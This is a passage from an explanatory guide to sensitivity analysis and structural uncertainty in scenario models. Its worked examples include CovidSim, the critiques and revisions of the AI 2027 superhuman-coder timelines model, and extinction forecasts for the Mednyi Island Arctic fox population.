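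The inner loop needn't be very long. With n runs for each set of inputs, chance adds 0.124/n to the variance of the estimated shares. Chance accounts for 22% of that variance with 10 runs and about 3% with 100. For the same total of 100,000 runs, a modeller usually learns more about the inputs from 1,000 sets with 100 runs each than from 100 sets with 1,000 runs each. Modellers can't rely on software to separate chance variation from variation caused by the inputs. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* describes a case in which a global method called eFAST wrongly assigned chance variation to the inputs.

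### Screen the inputs with the Morris method

A full analysis of 20 inputs can take thousands of estimates of the share, each at a different set of input values. Modellers can first use Morris screening, a 1991 method that needs fewer estimates, to find the inputs worth studying. It changes one input at a time and repeats this from many starting points.

The modeller rescales every input to run from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point and moves one input by a step Δ. The result is an elementary effect:

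elementary effect = (share after the step − share before it) / Δ

Starting from the new point, the modeller then changes the next input, and continues until every input has changed once. A path through d inputs takes d + 1 evaluations and gives one elementary effect per input. Ten paths through 20 inputs take 10 × 21 = 210 evaluations.

Two numbers summarise the effects of each input: μ* is the average absolute effect, and σ is the standard deviation of the signed effects. A high μ* means the input matters. A high σ means its effect varies across the input space, either because it interacts with other inputs or because the response is curved. If μ* is close to zero, the modeller can usually fix the input at a reasonable value.

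Because μ* ignores the signs of the effects, opposite effects don't cancel. In the safety-margin model, raising the volatility from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the good share by +26, 0 and −26 points at drifts of −1%, 0 and +1%. The ordinary average of these changes is zero, but μ* is 17 points (with the full range as one step). A modeller who used the ordinary average would wrongly drop volatility.

Ten paths is a small sample. Newman and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of 10 to 100 evaluations per input, or 200 to 2,000 evaluations for 20 inputs. Screening also doesn't measure how much of the variance each input explains.

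### Divide the variance with Sobol indices

Sobol indices do measure this. Let Y be the output and X one of the inputs, and assume that the inputs are independent. The first-order index of X is

S = Var( E[Y | X] ) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average output when X has a particular value and all the other inputs vary. The index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. The total index is

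T = E[ Var( Y | all inputs except X ) ] / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X is the fraction of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X. It includes X's interactions with other inputs, so an input with a low first-order index can still have a high total index.

A simpler version of the capability and safety example is easy to solve by hand. Both scores are again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but a catastrophe now occurs whenever g exceeds s. Nothing within a run is random, so Y is always 1 or 0. Half of the combinations end in catastrophe, so the variance of Y is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

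For a given capability g, a catastrophe occurs if safety is below g, which has probability g. So E[Y | g] = g, and because g is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its variance is 1/12. Dividing by the variance of Y, which is 1/4, gives capability a first-order index of one third. For a given safety score s, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − s, which also has a variance of 1/12, so safety explains another third. The remaining third comes from the interaction between capability and safety.

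To find the total index of capability, suppose someone knows s but not g. The remaining variance is s(1 − s), which averages 1/6 over all values of s. Dividing by the overall variance, 1/4, gives two thirds, and the total index of safety is the same. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

One test of the safety-margin model uses drifts of −1%, 0 and +1% and volatilities of 0.1 and 0.2, all equally likely. Drift alone explains 79% of the variance in the good share, volatility alone explains none, and their interaction explains the other 21%. The total index of volatility is therefore 21%.

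Larger models require sampling. The modeller draws two independent tables, A and B, each with N sets of inputs, then makes a copy of A for each input and replaces that input's column with the one from B. Each copy differs from A only in the replaced input, so comparing the two gives that input's total index. The copy shares only that input with B, so comparing it with B gives the first-order index. With d inputs, there are d + 2 tables and N(d + 2) evaluations. According to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), N ranges from hundreds to thousands. With 20 inputs and an N of 1,000, the analysis takes 22,000 evaluations, about 100 times as many as the Morris screening. If each evaluation needs 100 runs, the total is 2.2 million runs.

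The usual calculation is unsuitable for inputs that depend on each other, such as two threats that both become more likely as AI grows more capable. Shapley effects can handle these inputs. An input's Shapley effect is the additional variance explained by learning that input, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be learned. In the simple example, learning capability first explains one third of the variance, and learning it after safety explains two thirds. The average is one half, so capability and safety share the variance equally and no variance is counted twice. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) adapts the method to failure events with correlated inputs.

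### Compare the failed runs with the survivors

The indices rank the inputs, but a modeller may also want to know which values lead to catastrophe. Regional sensitivity analysis, which Spear and Hornberger introduced in 1980, helps with this and suits yes-or-no outcomes. The modeller samples the inputs over their ranges, runs the model, and sorts the runs into failures and survivals, then compares how each input is distributed in the two groups.

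When a catastrophe occurs whenever g exceeds s, the average capability is two thirds in the failed runs and one third in the surviving runs. Capability is below 0.5 in 25% of the failed runs and 75% of the surviving runs. This gap of 50 percentage points is the largest at any level of capability, and is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Modellers can use this distance to rank the inputs.

In a model with random events, the same inputs can lead to failure in one run and survival in another. The modeller can still compare individual runs, or count a set of inputs as failed if its share of catastrophes exceeds a limit such as 10%. In the ten-point society, where the chance of a good year had three equally likely values, 79% of the extinct runs had the lowest chance and 3% had the highest. Analysts of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada similarly sorted their simulations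 by whether the radiation dose was above or below 0.2 millirem.

Comparing one input at a time can again hide an interaction. In the safety-margin example, each volatility is as common among the good runs as among the catastrophes, so the distance for volatility is zero. *Sensitivity analysis based on regional splits and regression trees (SARS-RT)* warns that plots of single inputs can be misinterpreted and proposes regression trees instead. A tree divides the runs by one input, then each group by another. It could separate positive drifts from negative ones and then show that volatility has opposite effects in the two groups. Scenario discovery extends this approach by searching for combinations of input ranges that contain many of the failures.

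### Test the ranges and the sample size

Every sensitivity index depends on the ranges the modeller chose. The next table uses the capability and safety example to show how much.

| Catastrophe rule and ranges | Share of catastrophes | Capability alone | Safety alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g exceeds s, both from 0 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| g exceeds s, g only from 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | 1% | 87% | 12% |
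| g exceeds s by 0.8, both from 0 to 1 | 2% | 12% | 12% | 77% |

Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. In the second row, the modeller is more confident about capability, and capability's first-order index falls from 33% to 1%, even though its effect on safety margins is the same as before. A low index can therefore mean either that an input has little effect or that the modeller gave it a narrow range. The bow-tie preprint's preventive barriers all have equally wide ranges, so any ranking of them partly reflects that choice.

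In the last row, interaction explains 77% of the variance because a catastrophe requires both high capability and low safety. Anyone who studies rare catastrophes could be misled by first-order indices alone, which would make both inputs look unimportant even though each has a total index of 88%.

Newman and colleagues compared seven methods on three environmental simulators and found that the methods generally ranked the inputs similarly. They considered the choice of input ranges particularly critical. One simulator, a crop model, produced plants with an implausible amount of leaf, and they had to narrow the ranges of some inputs before the analysis made sense. Modellers should check for impossible futures before calculating any sensitivity index. They should also repeat the analysis with wider and narrower ranges and report which conclusions change.

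The indices have Monte Carlo error too. The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with a second, independent sample and see whether the leading inputs keep the same ranking. If they don't, N is too small. Modellers can often add runs to an existing sample with regression methods. Newman and colleagues caution that this is harder with Morris and Sobol sampling, where the choice of points depends on N, so planning a large enough sample at the start is safer. Another check is to include a dummy input that the model never uses. Its true index is zero, so a high estimate indicates a problem with the sample or the code.

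### Agent-based models

Agent-based models simulate many individuals, such as people or animals, who follow rules and affect one another. A global analysis of these models takes a lot of computing because they include random events and take a long time to run. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) describes another difficulty. Some inputs matter only after a particular decision. The dose of fertiliser, for example, has no meaning if a simulated farmer doesn't use any. Standard variance-based methods assume that every combination of inputs makes sense, and the paper considers them inadequate for such models.

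*From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) proposes a staged workflow and demonstrates it on a toy predator-prey model. The modeller first measures how much the results vary between runs with the same inputs, then screens the inputs with simple statistical models. In the final stage, the modeller trains a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulation, and uses it to study nonlinear effects. A surrogate makes thousands of evaluations practical, but it may smooth over a sudden jump from mostly good runs to mostly catastrophes. Modellers should compare it with new runs of the full simulation near any such jump.

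A label such as "collapse" can also cover several kinds of failure. In *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, Rohr and Nardini (2025) summarise each simulation, group similar results, and identify the input values that produce each group. They demonstrated the method on simulated tumours. In a model of a society, it could separate a collapse caused by famine from one caused by war, even if the modeller gave both the same label.

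*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* instead calculates how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. This method is local, so it describes only one part of the input space. But it is useful for tracking how an input's influence changes over time, and the results can guide the sampling for a global analysis.

### The CovidSim analysis

CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, represents people individually, with contacts at home, school and work. The British government relied on it in part in choosing its COVID-19 policy in March and April 2020. In 2021 researchers from Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a global sensitivity analysis of the code. They studied the predicted number of deaths instead of a share of runs.

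CovidSim has 940 parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. The researchers selected 60 to vary, with advice from the model's developers. They ran three exploratory analyses, one each for interventions, the disease and geography, and kept 19 parameters for the final analysis. Each of the 19 was equally likely to take any value within limits based on data or expert opinion.

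Testing every combination of three values for each of 19 inputs would take more than a billion evaluations. The researchers instead used an adaptive method, which starts with few points and adds more only for the inputs that affect the result. They needed 3,000 evaluations for each of two policy scenarios. By comparison, *VECMAtk* (2020), which describes the software toolkit they used, reports that analyzing six inputs of another epidemic model took 15,121 samples.

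Three inputs explained about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The 19 first-order indices added up to a little under 80% in the first scenario and about 90% in the second, so interactions were fairly small. Interactions may not be small in a model of rare catastrophes, as the capability and safety example shows.

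According to the study's summary, the output is most sensitive to 19 of the 940 parameters. But the researchers varied only about 60 of the 940, so the claim depends on their and the developers' judgement that the rest didn't matter.

The researchers also measured how much the model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It averaged 0.195 for the inputs. For the predicted deaths, it was 0.61 in the scenario with stricter controls and 0.39 in the other, about three times and twice the input average. The summary's "up to 300%" refers to the threefold figure. These ratios also depend on which inputs the researchers included. Adding an irrelevant input with a wide range would raise the input average and make the model seem more robust.

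Imperial's original report predicted 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. A newer version of the code gave 9,500 with the original inputs. The average over the sampled inputs was almost double that, and the results included a small chance of five to six times the original figure. In the other scenario, the original inputs gave 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs gave the same number in under 200 days.

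Even with these wide ranges, neither scenario matched the recorded deaths well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both, and the researchers inferred that the real one had begun earlier than the original report assumed. They had varied the inputs but kept the model's equations fixed, and concluded that a forecast also has to account for uncertainty about the scenario and the model's structure.

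## Change the structure of the model

Varying a model's inputs, however widely, cannot show that one of its equations is wrong or that a pathway is missing, because every run uses the same equations.

The ten-point society shows how much an omission can matter. In the original model, it can die out only through too many bad years. With a 55% chance of a good year, 11.9% of runs end in extinction. Adding a 0.2% chance each year of a volcanic eruption that destroys the society, whatever its score, raises that share to 23.9%. A modeller who left eruptions out could not discover this effect by varying the chance of a good year, because no value of that input represents an eruption.

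Fitting the model to data can hide the fact that it leaves out eruptions. If 24% of such societies really died out, a modeller could match that figure without eruptions by lowering the chance of a good year from 55% to 53%. The model would then give the right share but overstate the danger from bad years, which would mislead anyone choosing between better harvests and better shelters.

Exploring structural uncertainty requires changing a model's equations, pathways or outcomes. Critics and the original builders have both publicly done this to a forecast of when AI will outperform human programmers.

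### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and a simulation to accompany it. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting firm FutureSearch on *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

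The headline result was a range of dates, which also describes shares of runs, because half the runs have produced a superhuman coder by the median date.

The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The simulation starts at 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each run draws a doubling time for the task length, with a median of 4.5 months, and a threshold length at which the AI counts as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central threshold was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work. His range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

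The program then adds time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts the delay before companies release their models. It also speeds up the simulated research as AI starts to help with it. Both forecasters got a median of 2027. The middle 80% of Lifland's runs reached the threshold between 2025 and 2039, and the middle 80% of Jurkovic's between 2025 and 2033.

### A curve that reaches infinity

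Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time and a 10% chance to one that grows by 10% with each doubling. He gave the other 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling on that curve takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third 3.65. The total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

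The total gets closer to 45 months as n grows but never passes it. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months, and the task length reaches infinity at that point, whatever the threshold. Rearranging the formula gives the task length after t months:

task length = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The formula's exponent is ln 2 divided by ln 0.9, and after 45 months the formula no longer gives real numbers. In June 2025, the physicist who blogs as titotal used it to calculate the task length for 2030 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and got a complex number with a negative real part.

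The next table gives the time the curve takes to reach each forecaster's central threshold, calculated from the formula without the model's other adjustments. As in the forecast, a year has 2,000 working hours, so 1.5 months is 250 hours, or about 10 doublings from 15 minutes. Ten years is 20,000 hours, or about 16 doublings.

| Change in the doubling time at each doubling | Months to reach 1.5-month tasks | Months to reach 10-year tasks | Months to reach infinity |
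|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | never |
| None | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% shorter | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

Lifland's central threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference moves the forecast arrival date by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only 8 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A modeller who tested the threshold only with shrinking doubling times would conclude that it hardly matters.

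The curve also sets a minimum for some shares, which wider ranges for the threshold and the starting length can't lower. It reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, so any run with a first doubling time below six months gets there within five years. With the forecast's own range of first doubling times, this happens in about two thirds of the runs that use the curve. Since 45% of Lifland's runs use it, about 30% of all his runs would pass any threshold within five years, whatever the starting length.

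### A start of 15 nanoseconds

Another reader had already tested this, titotal reports, by lowering the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is too short for any task. The most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

On the curve alone, the new starting point adds 36 doublings compared with a start of 15 minutes. If every doubling took the same time, AI would need 17 years to reach 1.5-month tasks. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would need just under 45 months, only 15 months more than from the 15-minute start.

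Lifland replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 do show that the model is sensitive to the starting length. He later agreed that the model behaves unreasonably when the starting length is very low. He thinks the case for shrinking doubling times is stronger for long tasks than for short ones, so anyone who lowers the starting length should also assign a lower probability to shrinking doubling times.

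The two sides were looking at different runs. The starting length strongly affects runs with constant doubling times, and these move the median back to 2035. It has little effect on runs with shrinking doubling times, so the peak stays in 2026, a problem that a modeller would have missed by looking only at the median.

The critique also objects that the forecasters gave the 10% no uncertainty range and little explanation. In an update dated May 2025, Lifland added a range, made several changes to the equations, and estimated how each change affected his median.

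| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median (trend version) |
|---|---|
| New equations for software progress, with diminishing returns | 13 months later |
| Shrinking doubling times become more likely as tasks get longer | 5 months later |
| A range for the share of progress that comes from software | 3 months later |
| A higher central value for that share | 1 month earlier |
| A range for the 10% | 1 month later |
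| New schedules for growth in staff and computing power | no change |

Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. The new equations for software progress had a larger effect than all the other changes combined. Each estimate comes from 5,000 runs, and Lifland warns that it could be off by a month or two.

The 10% input matters even though giving it a range has only a one-month effect. On the bare curve, a rate of 5% delays 1.5-month tasks by about 7 months, and a rate of 15% brings them forward by about 5. A range centred on 10% therefore spreads the dates out but barely moves the middle date.

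The forecast's code also contained an error that no choice of inputs would have exposed. AI speeds up research as it improves, and the program estimated this effect at points between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. If AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the intended formula gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the mistake in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted the model's median by about nine months.

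The critique had found a symptom of this error by running the simulation backwards. The simulation implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic believed that AI tools had sped up research by only 3 to 30%. Unlike the intended formula, the faulty one allows the multiplier to fall below 1 in earlier years, which would mean that AI had slowed research down. Running a model backwards is an easy way to test its equations, and it needs no new data if the modeller already has a view of what happened in those years.

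### Two curves through the same data

METR's record contained only 11 AI models. titotal fitted two curves to it, each with three adjustable numbers, and found that they matched the data almost equally well. On one, each doubling of the task length takes 8.4% less time than the last, and the task length becomes infinite before 2030. On the other, growth also speeds up, but the task length in 2030 is only a few months.

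The two curves separate only after the data end, so, as with World3's scenarios, goodness of fit can't show which is right. Lifland replied that the second curve seemed less plausible to him than his own, but the 11 data points couldn't confirm this judgement about how AI will develop.

The argument for a curve that reaches infinity is that skills carry over to longer tasks. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may take more new skill. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team, adds that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length must have an infinite task length.

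But METR measures whether an AI completes tasks, not whether it beats people. If longer tasks are always a little harder, the AI's success rate will fall below 80% at some finite length. Lifland and Jurkovic raised this point in a footnote. They thought very long task lengths would still lend some support to their curve, but weren't sure how much. A reader made the same objection on the AI Futures Project's blog, and the team again defended the curve.

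The critique also draws six curves with other shapes. A forecaster could defend each one by ignoring some of the data points, though titotal endorses none of them. Five reach Lifland's 10-year threshold between mid-2026 and 2035, and the sixth levels off at 10 hours and never reaches it.

### Steps that nobody listed

Lifland preferred the model's other version, which makes the missing steps more explicit. It starts when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters listed the gaps between that point and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. The AI has to handle longer tasks, larger programs, vaguer instructions, several projects at once and a company's specialised work, and then do it all faster and more cheaply. Unlike the bow-tie model of losing control over AI, this version also assumes that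 if one gap proves hard to close, the others probably will too.

Lifland's central estimates add up to 42.5 months, including 5.5 months for "other" gaps that nobody had thought of. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for these gaps. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this way of forecasting AI has a poor record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires and find more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed.

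An item for the unknown is better than none, because it allows for a pathway the model has missed. But its size can't be based on data about that pathway, since nobody has identified it. Lifland's range for the item was 1 to 30 months. Anyone using the forecast can at least double the item and see how much the result changes.

The RE-Bench forecast also shows how testing a range of values can miss a structural problem. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed that it would level off at about 2.0, and found that moving this ceiling up or down by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, the score required for mastery, so the curve always reached it eventually. The critique points out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never master the benchmark. Lifland reasonably replied that existing solutions already scored 1.0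 and that much higher scores were clearly possible.

The ceiling had no direct effect on the forecast. The simulation drew the date of mastery from ranges that the forecasters had chosen, with the fitted curve as one consideration. Correcting the curve would not have changed the results, which is a good reason to check the code as well as the description.

FutureSearch also used this version, with its own estimates, and got a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for factors outside the model, it settled on 2033. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that the firm disagreed with its co-authors about what it would take to build such a system.

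### The December 2025 replacement

The AI 2027 team replaced its model in December 2025. The old model gave median arrival dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. The team said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

To explain the difference, the team ran both models with every input at Lifland's central value. With the shrinking doubling times, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The team broke the five-year difference down roughly as follows.

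| Reason for the later date | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research also depends on computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly the growth in task length | 1 year |

About 0.6 of a year in the last row came from AI progressing more slowly than the old central values predicted. Most of the five years came from reconsidering how research works, which the team could have done in April 2025. Correcting the faulty formula explains part of the first row. The old model's ranges offered some protection, because 2031 lies inside both forecasters' original 80% intervals. But anyone who planned around the median would have been about five years too early, by the team's later estimate.

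The new model still relies heavily on the shape of the curve. Its milestone is now an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole programming staff. According to the team's sensitivity analysis, the forecast depends most on how much easier each doubling gets, how long doublings take now, and the task length required. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the first input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gives 2029, but a constant doubling time changes that to 2034. If he also assumes the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the date becomes 2030.

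The required task length is still largely a guess. In a 2026 update, one team member cut it from three years to one, which brings the forecast date forward by about seven months if task length doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate early that year was about 125 years. At the same pace, requiring 125 years instead of one delays the date by 31 months, so colleagues who agree on every equation can still get very different dates. The team members also adjust the model's output by judgement before they state their own forecasts.

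### A map that left out most good futures

A model's structure can distort its estimate for one outcome while its estimate for another still looks right. The Map of AI Futures is an interactive flowchart where users set the probability of each answer to a series of questions about AI. It multiplies the probabilities along each path, then totals the results separately for good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes.

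One user of the flowchart reported that his answers gave an 8.9% chance of extinction and a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, with the rest ambiguous. His own estimates were 10% for extinction, 88% for utopia and 2% for something ambiguous. He suspected that the flowchart lacked a few key paths or that the framing of its questions didn't match how he saw the world.

The two figures for extinction differ by about one percentage point, but those for good outcomes differ by 87, so a check on extinction alone would have made the map look accurate. He could probably have moved the sliders to bring the map's figure closer to 88%, but only by giving answers he didn't believe. His gut feeling may have been wrong, and working through a flowchart can expose that. But such a large conflict calls for a closer look at the paths before anyone quotes either number. The map's creator made this fairly easy by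 inviting users to copy the code and draw their own flowcharts.

### When a small error in an equation matters

All models simplify, so every scenario model contains structural errors. Some philosophers of science have argued that even small ones can make a model's probabilities useless.

Let x be the number of fish in a lake as a fraction of the most it can hold, and suppose the next year's fraction is 4x(1 − x). When the lake is very crowded, food runs out and the population crashes the next year. The population counts as collapsed if it falls below 15% of the maximum. Among runs that start anywhere between 16% and 95%, more than 99.9% collapse within 50 years.

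If anglers take 4.25% of the fish each year and the modeller has left them out, the true equation is 3.83x(1 − x). The lake never gets more than 95.75% full, so the population never falls below 15.6% the following year, and none of the runs collapses. Leaving out the anglers therefore changes the share of runs that collapse from zero to almost 100%, and trying other starting populations would not have revealed the error. A modeller who also varied the 4 in the equation might have noticed it, because this catch only rescales that number, but most omissions don't correspond so closely to an existing input.

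Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith made the general argument in 2014, also using fish as the example. They imagined a forecaster who samples the starting conditions correctly but uses a nonlinear equation that is slightly wrong. The forecaster's probabilities can be far from the true ones, and someone who bets on them can be ruined. On this view, a modeller who has carefully sampled every input may still have no reason to trust the resulting share.

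Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg replied in 2019 that such examples show only that small changes to a model's structure can have large effects. In their view, the mathematical results behind the argument don't establish that such changes generally do. The fish example supports them on this point. If a collapse means falling below 16% instead of 15%, nearly every run of both equations eventually collapses, and leaving out the anglers makes almost no difference to the long-run share.

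The reply convincingly answers the claim that small errors make all such forecasts worthless, but it doesn't establish whether a particular share is reliable. That depends on the outcome and the threshold, and a modeller can find out by changing the equations and checking how much the share changes.

### Build rival models and test the pathways

The simplest test is to run at least two structures that fit the evidence about equally well and report their results separately. The April 2025 forecast mixed three curves in one distribution, which can make a share of runs merely repeat the weights the modeller gave each curve. With central inputs, the curve alone reaches 10-year tasks within four years only if doubling times shrink. The share of runs that reach them by then therefore equals the weight on shrinking doubling times, which is 45% for Lifland and 40% for Jurkovic. Modellers who combine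 structures should publish the weights next to the result.

Removing a pathway shows how much the result depends on it. When titotal switched off the speed-up from AI helping with research, the median date in Lifland's preferred version became four years later, but the most common date stayed about the same. Lifland published similar comparisons with his May 2025 update. Removing the speed-up is more useful than slightly changing its size, because critics doubt that the model represents this effect correctly at all.

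Adding a pathway is harder, since the modeller has to think of it first. The things a forecast explicitly excludes are a good place to start. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains. Suppose, for illustration, that these have a combined 10% chance of interrupting progress each year. Then 23% of runs are interrupted before a superhuman coder arrives if it is 29 months away, and 47% if it is 73 months away. Leaving out interruptions therefore matters most in the runs that were already slow, and makes the forecast's tail of late dates too short.

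An independent rebuild of a model can show whether a result depends on details of the original. METR's 2026 note describes a rebuild that took about 15 hours and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the December 2025 model. It assumes that AI can do a fraction f of the work of AI research, rather than using task lengths, and that people spend all their time on the rest. Each person then gets 1/(1 − f) times as much work done, which is twice as much at 50% automation and 100 times as much at 99%. Better software raises f, which speeds up further work on software.

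The rebuilt model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. That date depends mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI must become to automate each further part of the work. The other inputs have modest effects. METR concludes that the original model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

The rebuilt model's result is useful evidence that the 2032 date doesn't depend on a curve that reaches infinity. But the two models measure different milestones, and they aren't fully independent. The note describes its inputs as educated guesses drawn from other timelines models and from asking around, and its later growth in computing power approximates the original's. The rebuilt model may also understate the uncertainty. Lifland thought it gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and its author agreed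 that his own view was more uncertain. The note says that reasonable models will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down, but the rebuilt model leaves out both possibilities. A rebuild is a stronger test if the second team chooses its inputs and pathways before seeing the first team's answer.

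## Compare with extinction forecasts for animal populations

Rebuilding a model can show whether its result depends on its details, but testing whether the result is true requires comparing it with real events. Biologists who simulate animal populations can sometimes do this. *An agent-based model of an endangered population of the Arctic fox* (Brilliantova, Pletenev and colleagues, 2018) simulates the future of the foxes on Mednyi Island in the North Pacific. The island had up to a thousand foxes until an outbreak of ear mange between 1970 and 1980 killed most of the cubs. The population partly recovered, then held steady at around 100 adults. In 99% of the simulation runs, it went extinct within 50 years.

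Biologists forecast extinctions using population viability analysis. They estimate survival and breeding rates from field data, simulate births, deaths and, often, random good and bad years, and count the runs in which the population falls below a set size within a given time. They call such a fall quasi-extinction, because a few animals may still be alive. According to *Population Viability Analysis*, a guide to the literature, the results help conservationists set priorities and choose between interventions.

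### A small error in cub survival

In each year of the fox simulation, every fox first survives the winter or dies, with odds that depend on its age and sex. Yearlings and adults without a partner then move between 60 home ranges in search of a mate. Finally, adult females with a male in their range have a 50% chance of breeding, and yearlings have a 10% chance. The average litter is four. A run lasts up to 50 years. It stops earlier if fewer than 10 foxes remain, which counts as extinction, or if the population reaches 500, the island's assumed capacity. Cubs don't count towards either limit.

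The researchers ran each setting 100 times. The foxes died out in every run that started with 20 or 70 of them, in 99% of runs that started with the default of 120, and in 2% of runs that started with 470. The 2% doesn't show that a large population is safe. Populations that started with 220 or more foxes typically shrank by 2 to 3% a year in the first decade. If 470 foxes declined by 3% a year, about 100 would remain after 50 years, so many runs may have stopped while the population was still declining. Others may have stopped early because the population grew by 30 foxes and reached the upper limit.

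The next table shows the share of runs in which a starting population of 120 foxes went extinct when the researchers raised the yearly survival of one age group.

| Increase in yearly survival | Cubs | Yearlings | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 93% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 58% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Cub survival has a large effect because foxes have so many cubs. If 100 adult females all have mates, they produce about 50 litters and 200 cubs a year, so raising survival by 0.05 adds 10 young foxes. That increase brought the simulated population's average growth close to zero, and 45% of runs were undecided after 50 years. Another increase of 0.05 raised average growth well above zero, and 95% of runs reached 500 foxes.

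Brilliantova and colleagues put the error in their estimate of cub survival at 0.05, so their data can't distinguish a 99% share from a 55% share. They tagged 517 cubs, a large sample for a wild population. Even with perfect tracking, a sample of that size would leave an error of about 0.04 (two standard errors), and halving that error would take four times as many cubs.

They acknowledge that the default result contradicts the real population, which had been stable for 20 years. They suggest that some default values are wrong or that the model is too simple. For example, it leaves out changes in the food supply and families in which several females share one male.

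### How much data a forecast needs

Ludwig (1996) objected in *Uncertainty and the Assessment of Extinction Probabilities* that simple simulations use a single set of parameters and ignore uncertainty about them. In 1999 he warned that extinction probabilities estimated from a poorly fitted model and a short record have wide confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Hakoyama (2025) reviews the dispute that followed in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*. Fieberg and Ellner concluded in 2000 that forecasts are reliable for only 10 to 20% of the length of the monitoring period. By that rule, a reliable 100-year forecast would need 500 to 1,000 years of records.

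Their argument concerns forecasts made from yearly counts alone. The logarithm of the population then behaves like the safety margin, and the standard error of its drift is again s/√n, where s is the volatility and n is the number of yearly changes observed. Over a horizon of T years, this error adds up to Ts/√n, while the random variation over the same period is s√T. The ratio of the two is √(T/n), whatever the volatility, so the error matters more as the horizon grows relative to the record. Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, give the resulting 95% interval for an estimated risk P:

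Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) − 1.96√(T/n) ) to Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) + 1.96√(T/n) )

Φ is the bell-curve function from the first-passage formula, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula assumes exact counts, known volatility, and a threshold that is far away compared with the random variation. The next table gives intervals calculated from the formula.

| Estimated risk | Horizon 10% of the record | Horizon 20% of the record | Horizon equal to the record |
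|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27–73% | 19–81% | 2.5–97.5% |
| 5% | 1–15% | 0.6–22% | 0.02–62% |
| 0.1% | 0.01–0.7% | 0.004–1.3% | under 0.001–13% |

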